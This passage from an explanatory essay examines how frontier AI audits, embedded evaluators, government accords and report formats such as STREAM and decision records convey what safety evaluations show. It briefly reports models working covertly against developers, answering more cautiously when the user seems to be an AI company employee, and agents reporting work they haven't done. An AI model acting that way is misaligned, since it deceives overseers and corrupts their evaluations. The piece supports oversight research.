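| AAL-3 | Years of broad access turned up no serious problem | Years of broad access confirmed that the safeguards are poor |

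The company in the bottom right cell has the higher assurance level but the worse safeguards, and readers need to know both. For example, METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report accepted the conclusion but not the evidence offered for it, and a single grade would have hidden one of those judgements.

Many readers would probably still mistake the level for a safety grade. Nobody seems to have tested this with AALs, but investors in the audit experiment by Bowlin and colleagues made much the same mistake when they read a rating of the accounts as a rating of the asset.

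Cooperation between companies and auditors could make the confusion worse. Brundage and colleagues mostly give favourable findings as examples, because they expect companies to cooperate with auditors and fix problems before publication. Fixing problems early is good for safety, but if nearly every published AAL-3 report is favourable, readers will learn to associate the level with safe companies. A company that expects bad results may also choose a shallower audit, which would make the association partly real.

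A single assurance level can also understate evidence of a dangerous capability, because a model's success in a test proves more than its failure. If an AAL-1 auditor watches a model write a working cyberattack, "limited assurance" is far too weak a description of that evidence, even if the audit was short.

Under the proposal, a full report contains the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. The proposal guarantees the public only a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions. Without the reasoning, outsiders would have to rely heavily on the assurance level.

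### Would licensed auditors give false reassurance?

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has proposed that governments set safety outcomes and license private "independent verification organisations" to check whether developers meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023, in which the private regulators could also impose penalties.

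The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks such verifiers would compete to be quick, cheap and undemanding. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares them with the rating agencies that gave AAA grades to mortgage securities. Governments had certified those agencies too, banks could shop among them, and the penalties for a bad rating came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

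He finds a similar weakness in accounting. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the Enron scandal, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

Customers sometimes correct this problem. People who buy a building want a strict fire inspection because they would suffer if it burned down. Scholl doubts that AI customers would be as demanding, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on others. Some might prefer a lenient verifier, taking the choice as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features.

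Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve safety testing. This seems the weakest step in his argument, because whoever assigned the work could send more of it to verifiers whose findings held up when someone repeated their audits. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy. That would require a body able to repeat audits, and Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator.

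The comparison with credit ratings isn't exact either, since AAA ratings on company bonds held up well under the same fee system. But AI is closer to mortgage securities than to company bonds, because it has new products, a short safety record and a few large clients. On balance, the history supports Scholl's worry about who pays for audits.

Supporters of independent verification compare it with the current system, where developers mostly test themselves. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the political choices about what to do with them. Scholl replies that vaccines are still politically contested despite the facts about their safety. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that verification would let insurers cover catastrophic AI risks, which they struggle to do without a trusted outside assessment. It adds that testing groups,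 cybersecurity companies and audit firms already have much of the expertise. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have to keep some safety evidence secret, so publishing more can't fully replace having an expert examine that evidence in private.

Even a lenient verifier provides some information if unsafe developers fail more often than safe ones. But governments and customers may relax more than that information justifies, and Fathom's legal protection would add to this danger by weakening a developer's own reasons for caution. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, also warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would make things worse. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives outside evaluations the more modest role of providing additional evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

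### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they found. They would get about as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams have. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The main dispute was over publication. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic reserved the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but said it would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that a company that begins by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects commercial and political interests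 to decide what gets redacted.

Chiodo's position is hard to apply in full, because a report with working attack instructions would help attackers. An opinion article in Financial Express suggests a more practical arrangement, in which the company could correct errors and point out security risks, and an independent reviewer could decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and a note of any serious disagreement.

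OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.
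- OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

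Under these terms, readers can learn that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they may still be unable to judge the conclusion because OpenAI can remove the evidence for it.

The access is also narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo's four months and its access to internal material look closest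 to AAL-2. AAL-3 would require continuous access to internal messages about safety.

Six METR researchers received employee-level access at Anthropic in October. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He welcomed the step but expected the team to find real problems in the areas it had time for and to leave other areas unreviewed. The team's reports will therefore need to list the areas it did not review.

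Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, according to Tom's Guide. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for an audit at AAL-3.

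Working inside a company can also affect the evidence. Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators may become friends with the people they assess. In August, Transluce found that AI models adapt to who the user appears to be, and tend to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator using an employee's account could see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

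Some outside reports already describe the access their reviewers had. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report states that METR received non-public material from the company and used some from an earlier review, with details in an appendix. The title of METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident signals the report's limited depth by calling it a "Brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The incident produced too many records for people to read in full. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, notes that the investigators used other AI agents to search for harmful actions and acknowledged that this method had limitations and biases.

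### The White House accord and the state laws

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026) and creates no new regulatory requirement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them and an independent board committee, and to hire an external auditor or evaluator. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems work and reports to the committee, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

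Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality. Customers might also mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement, which would be an abstraction error. (Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications could help her business.)

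California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers design their own risk management and publish evidence about it, and government bodies can verify their claims. The law does not require outside audits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

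Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 2028 will require large frontier developers to hire a third party for an annual independent audit. Under the provision, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the law's own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. A developer could comply fully and still have a weak framework, much as Silicon Valley Bank could follow the accounting rules while taking reckless risks.

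| Scheme | What the outsider examines | Disclosure of access, scope and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo | Four claims about models working against their developers | Public reports must cover methods, limitations and questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work | The auditor reports to a board committee, with no common method |
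| California's SB 53 | No compulsory audit | Developers publish their own evidence about risks |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yearly compliance with the law, from 2028 | Developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards |

Of these four, only the voluntary agreement with Apollo spells out how a public report should describe its own gaps.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

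An accurate audit reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations since March 2023. It classified 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

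Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to attribute it to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

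Companies may have acted on some of the warnings counted in the 86% figure. A developer might fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or fix it without crediting the evaluator, and the study would count both as no response. The researchers describe their result only as limited public evidence of action. (One of them, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.) Still, an outsider who reads an alarming evaluation usually can't find out whether the company did anything about it.

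The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for access, company responses, verification and follow-up. An auditor that returned each year could privately check its earlier findings and publish how many the company had fixed, without revealing how to exploit the rest.

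## Report formats that connect an AI evaluation to a decision

Anyone acting on an evaluation needs to know how far off the result might be, but researchers often leave this out. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic work on whether AI hiring tools treat groups of applicants fairly. Of 28 reports of results, 21 (75%) included only a point estimate, four included a measure of variability for every result, and three included one for only some results.

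Wilson and colleagues took the 28 reports from studies listed in an earlier survey of hiring algorithms by Fabris and colleagues (2025). The sample was not random and included only academic work, so the 75% figure may not hold for AI evaluation as a whole. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a much larger review with a similar result, in which only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

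Even a proper confidence interval can leave out most of the uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed an earlier test in which a language model ranked the CVs of equally qualified Black and white men. For each job, they took the top 50 candidates and divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. Under a traditional legal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discrimination.

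The ratio fell below 0.8 in 55% of cases, with a 95% interval of 54% to 57%. It fell below 0.67, another common cut-off, in only 21%. The choice of cut-off therefore changed the result by much more than the width of the interval. An employer who saw only the 55% and its interval would think the result was nearly certain.

### STREAM and the NIST guidance

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for developers' reports. These cover the threat, the test's design and scoring, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. A grader awards one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

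STREAM's most useful criterion for a decision-maker is that a report should state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. In one of STREAM's example answers, a score below 60% is strong evidence that an AI model lacks expert-level skill at fixing laboratory problems. The test is multiple-choice and easier than real laboratory work, and science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer must test further. OpenAI's report on o3 did not link scores to conclusions in this way. STREAM also calls for reports to state what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether anyone disagreed with it.

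*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three were published before STREAM. None included an example question or met the criterion on stating what would prove the conclusion wrong.

The comparison also shows that a small omission can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. The test's creators later ran the version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used but had not explained how that format might affect the scores, so a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

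STREAM grades the report rather than the model, so a developer can earn full marks for a badly flawed test if the report gives outsiders enough detail to see the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far.

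In a statistical companion published the following February, NIST criticised benchmark reports for unstated assumptions, confusion about what "performance" means, and poor estimates of uncertainty. "Performance" can mean how a model did on the exact questions in the benchmark or how it would do on similar ones, and the uncertainty interval should be wider in the second case.

Government guidance does less to help readers interpret the number. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, issued guidance on automated tests in July but left the interpretation of results out of its scope.

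### Evaluation Cards

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes an online tool that gathers published test results and marks what is missing from them. By June 2026 the tool held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Its underlying framework covers five stages of an evaluation.

| Stage | What evaluators should report |
|---|---|
| Design | The goal, the quality the test is meant to measure, and grounds for thinking that it does |
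| Before the test | Scoring rules, comparison scores, and precautions against leaked answers |
| During the test | The settings, a log of each run, and any changes along the way |
| Afterwards | Who can use the data, and whether anyone maintains the benchmark |
| Publication | How the evaluators reached the result, and what others need to repeat it |

The card's fields include what a score means, which sources of uncertainty the evaluators counted or left out, and the point at which the measure saturates. For METR's time horizon, an evaluator could write, on the same card as the number, that the interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from errors in the human completion times, and that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

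The tool does not yet show all of this, because it mostly displays what software can extract from published sources. A live index of saturation is only planned. The tool can already trace a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the exact question set, subset and scoring rule.

For each result, the card also shows whether someone else could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The default view is in plain language, with warnings such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." For each benchmark, it states what the test measures, the main caveat and the intended use. Researchers can open a detailed view. Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no grades or pass marks, so that the card doesn't become another label.

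At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the model scores. For the typical benchmark, the tool found only 10.7% of the documentation it looks for. The 10.7% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a match in the tool's main source of documentation. Most would therefore score badly even if their creators had documented them well elsewhere.

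### The Transparency and Decision-Relevance Record

In *The Illusion of Evaluation* (November 2026), Palia, Gully and Brooks of Microsoft present a template that begins with the decision instead of the test. Each record has 13 groups of fields and covers one version of a product, one claim about it, and one decision that depends on the claim.

| Field group | What the reader should learn |
|---|---|
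| Proposed decision | What someone plans to do, who decides, and when they will review it |
| Required claim | What must be true for the decision to be sound |
| System boundary | The model version, tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Risk | Who could come to harm, and how |
| Measurement | What the test measures, and how that relates to the harm |
| Scenarios | Where the test cases came from, and what they miss |
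| Procedure | How the test differed from real use |
| Scoring | Who or what judged success, and any known errors |
| Outcome check | What actually happened, as opposed to what the AI reported |
| Results | Counts, missing runs and intervals |
| Controls | Which safeguards the testers tried, and what risk remains |
| Evidence transfer | Why a result from one version should apply to another |
| Decision synthesis | The narrowest claim the evidence supports, and what to do about it |

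The outcome check matters for AI agents because they can report work they haven't done. If an AI customer service agent writes that it has issued a refund, the tester still needs to check the account for the refund.

Reviewers classify the evidence as supporting, partially supporting, not supporting, or contradicting the claim, or as indeterminate. They can also record the outcome of the decision as "insufficient evidence", which a pass-fail report doesn't allow. The record names the person who accepted the remaining uncertainty and includes a review date. It expires when specified parts of the product or its surroundings change.

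The record is tied to one decision because the same result can justify one action but not another. Suppose testers try hard to make a coding agent leak a password and succeed in 3 of 50 attempts. One confirmed leak is enough reason to fix the fault. But the 6% rate doesn't predict how often ordinary users will cause a leak, because they won't be trying to.

| | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | Decision record |
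|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A developer's report on chemical and biological tests | Published scores for thousands of models | One claim about one product version |
| Link to a decision | Scores that would indicate or exclude a dangerous ability | The benchmark's intended use | A named decision and decision-maker |
| When to think again | Evidence that would prove the conclusion wrong | A field for outdated models and benchmarks, empty so far | A review date and a list of triggers |

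### Rewriting "the model passed the biology evaluation"

Suppose a university gives 5,000 students an AI research assistant. A filter blocks detailed virology questions, which sometimes interferes with coursework, so the biology department asks to turn the filter off. The supplier's report states that "the model passed the biology evaluation". The university's safety officer takes this to mean that the assistant can't help anyone make a dangerous virus, and approves the request.

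"Passed" here means that the model lacks a dangerous skill, though it could also be read to mean that the model knows a lot of biology. The supplier used the 60% cut-off from STREAM's example. A filled record, shortened to the most important fields, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision affected | Whether to switch off the virology filter for all students; the safety officer decides |
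| Version | Lab Assistant 4.2, with web search |
| Claim | Without the filter, the product cannot give novices expert-level help with virology experiments |
| Evidence | In December 2026, version 4.1 answered 66 of 120 questions correctly (55%). The supplier had decided beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against the ability |
| 95% interval | 46% to 64% |
| Untested conditions | Web search, follow-up questions, and changes made in version 4.2 |
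| Outcome | Insufficient evidence |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or its tools |
| What would overturn it | For switching off: a retest of version 4.2 with web search, with the whole interval below 60%. Against: one confirmed case of expert-level help to a novice |

The interval comes from the usual approximation for a percentage:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.55 ± 0.09

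The interval's upper end is above the 60% cut-off, so the model may have passed because of which questions were in the test. With about 400 questions and the same 55% score, the whole interval would fall below the cut-off. But a longer test of the old version would provide no evidence about web search, which could give a student the answers the model lacks.

The safety officer now keeps the filter on and asks for a retest. The separate decision about whether to buy the assistant with the filter on does not change, because it never depended on this claim.

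The record can also support switching off the filter. If version 4.2 had scored 30% with web search, the interval would run from about 22% to 38%. The university would then have a much better case for switching it off, even though the supplier's original sentence would have been the same.

### Length, boilerplate and missing fields

The shortened record has nine entries, but the full template has more than a hundred items for each claim, so a company making 20 safety claims about a product would need to fill in over 2,000. Palia and colleagues suggest matching the detail to how severe, reversible and uncertain the possible harm is. STREAM is lighter, with a three-page template, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria.

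A longer report also takes more work to read. Schwartz and Waters cite research suggesting that technical detail without context can leave decision-makers less sure what to do. The safety officer needs only the nine entries, and the rest of the report is for a specialist checking the supplier's work.

Evaluation Cards collect information automatically, which saves evaluators most of the writing, but they can't include explanations that nobody wrote. For example, the field linking to a plan registered before the test was empty for every benchmark.

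Companies may also fill the fields with boilerplate, as some auditors did when regulators asked them for extra disclosures. For example, "Real-world performance may differ" could go under "untested conditions" in any record. Palia and colleagues warn of "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for completing the form instead of reasoning well. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. A buyer can check an entry by asking whether it would be equally true of a competitor's product. "The supplier did not test web search" passes, because a competitor may have tested it.

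Each format gives some protection against companies filling in only the parts that suit them. Evaluation Cards show what is missing. STREAM gives no credit for missing information, unless the developer withheld it as sensitive and an independent party that has seen it vouches for it. In the decision record, a company can write "not assessed", or "withheld" with a reason. But the company still chooses which claims get a record, so it could leave out a claim that its own tests contradict. A customer who starts from the decision can more easily notice the omission, because they know which claim they need and can ask for it.

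### When the summary drops the fields

A short format can easily lose the main uncertainty, as an example from Wilson and colleagues shows. They propose a one-page AI Risk Report Card with boxes for the activity, the possible harm, its severity, chance variation, gaps in knowledge and the overall risk. Their completed card for the CV-ranking model gives the 54% to 57% range and notes that experts disagree about what counts as harm. It omits the 21% result from the other cut-off, although that result best illustrates the kind of uncertainty their paper argues for reporting.

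The decision record ends with one sentence that states the finding, what the evidence does not establish, and the recommended action. For the university, it might read: "Keep the virology filter on for students until the supplier retests Lab Assistant 4.2 with web search, because the December test covered an older version and its score could reflect chance." This is about 30 words long, compared with the supplier's six. Copying the whole sentence preserves the limits, though a busy manager could still cut it after "students".

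An organisation can enforce an expiry date without relying on readers by setting its approval of a product to lapse automatically on that date. Somebody then has to look at the evidence again, even if every summary left the date out.

### Tests on actual decision-makers

None of the papers that introduce these formats reports an experiment on whether people make better decisions with them. Palia and colleagues want their record to remain a proposal until studies show whether it narrows claims, exposes weak arguments or affects decisions. Wilson and colleagues say the usefulness of their card is untested.

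Reuel and colleagues come closest to testing whether a format improves decisions. They interviewed 12 people who evaluate AI, build it or work on policy. The feedback was mostly positive, and one policy interviewee said the cards saved a huge amount of time. But people can like a format without making better decisions, and a systematic study of how they use the cards is still to come. McCaslin and colleagues took advice from 23 experts and had five people grade two reports with a late draft of STREAM. The grading tested whether graders agree with each other, not whether a reader would act differently. NIST invited business decision-makers to comment on its draft but did not plan to publish the comments.

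Experiments on other kinds of report give mixed evidence on whether more detail helps. Readers of climate reports understood likelihood words better with numbers beside them, but investors in the audit game did worse with a more detailed grade.

A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could ask purchasing managers to decide whether to buy invented products, giving one group the sentence "the model passed", a second group the filled record, and a third a colleague's summary of the record, since many managers will see only that. Some products should have strong evidence and others weak evidence, because if all the evidence were weak, a format that frightened managers into refusing everything would look like a success.
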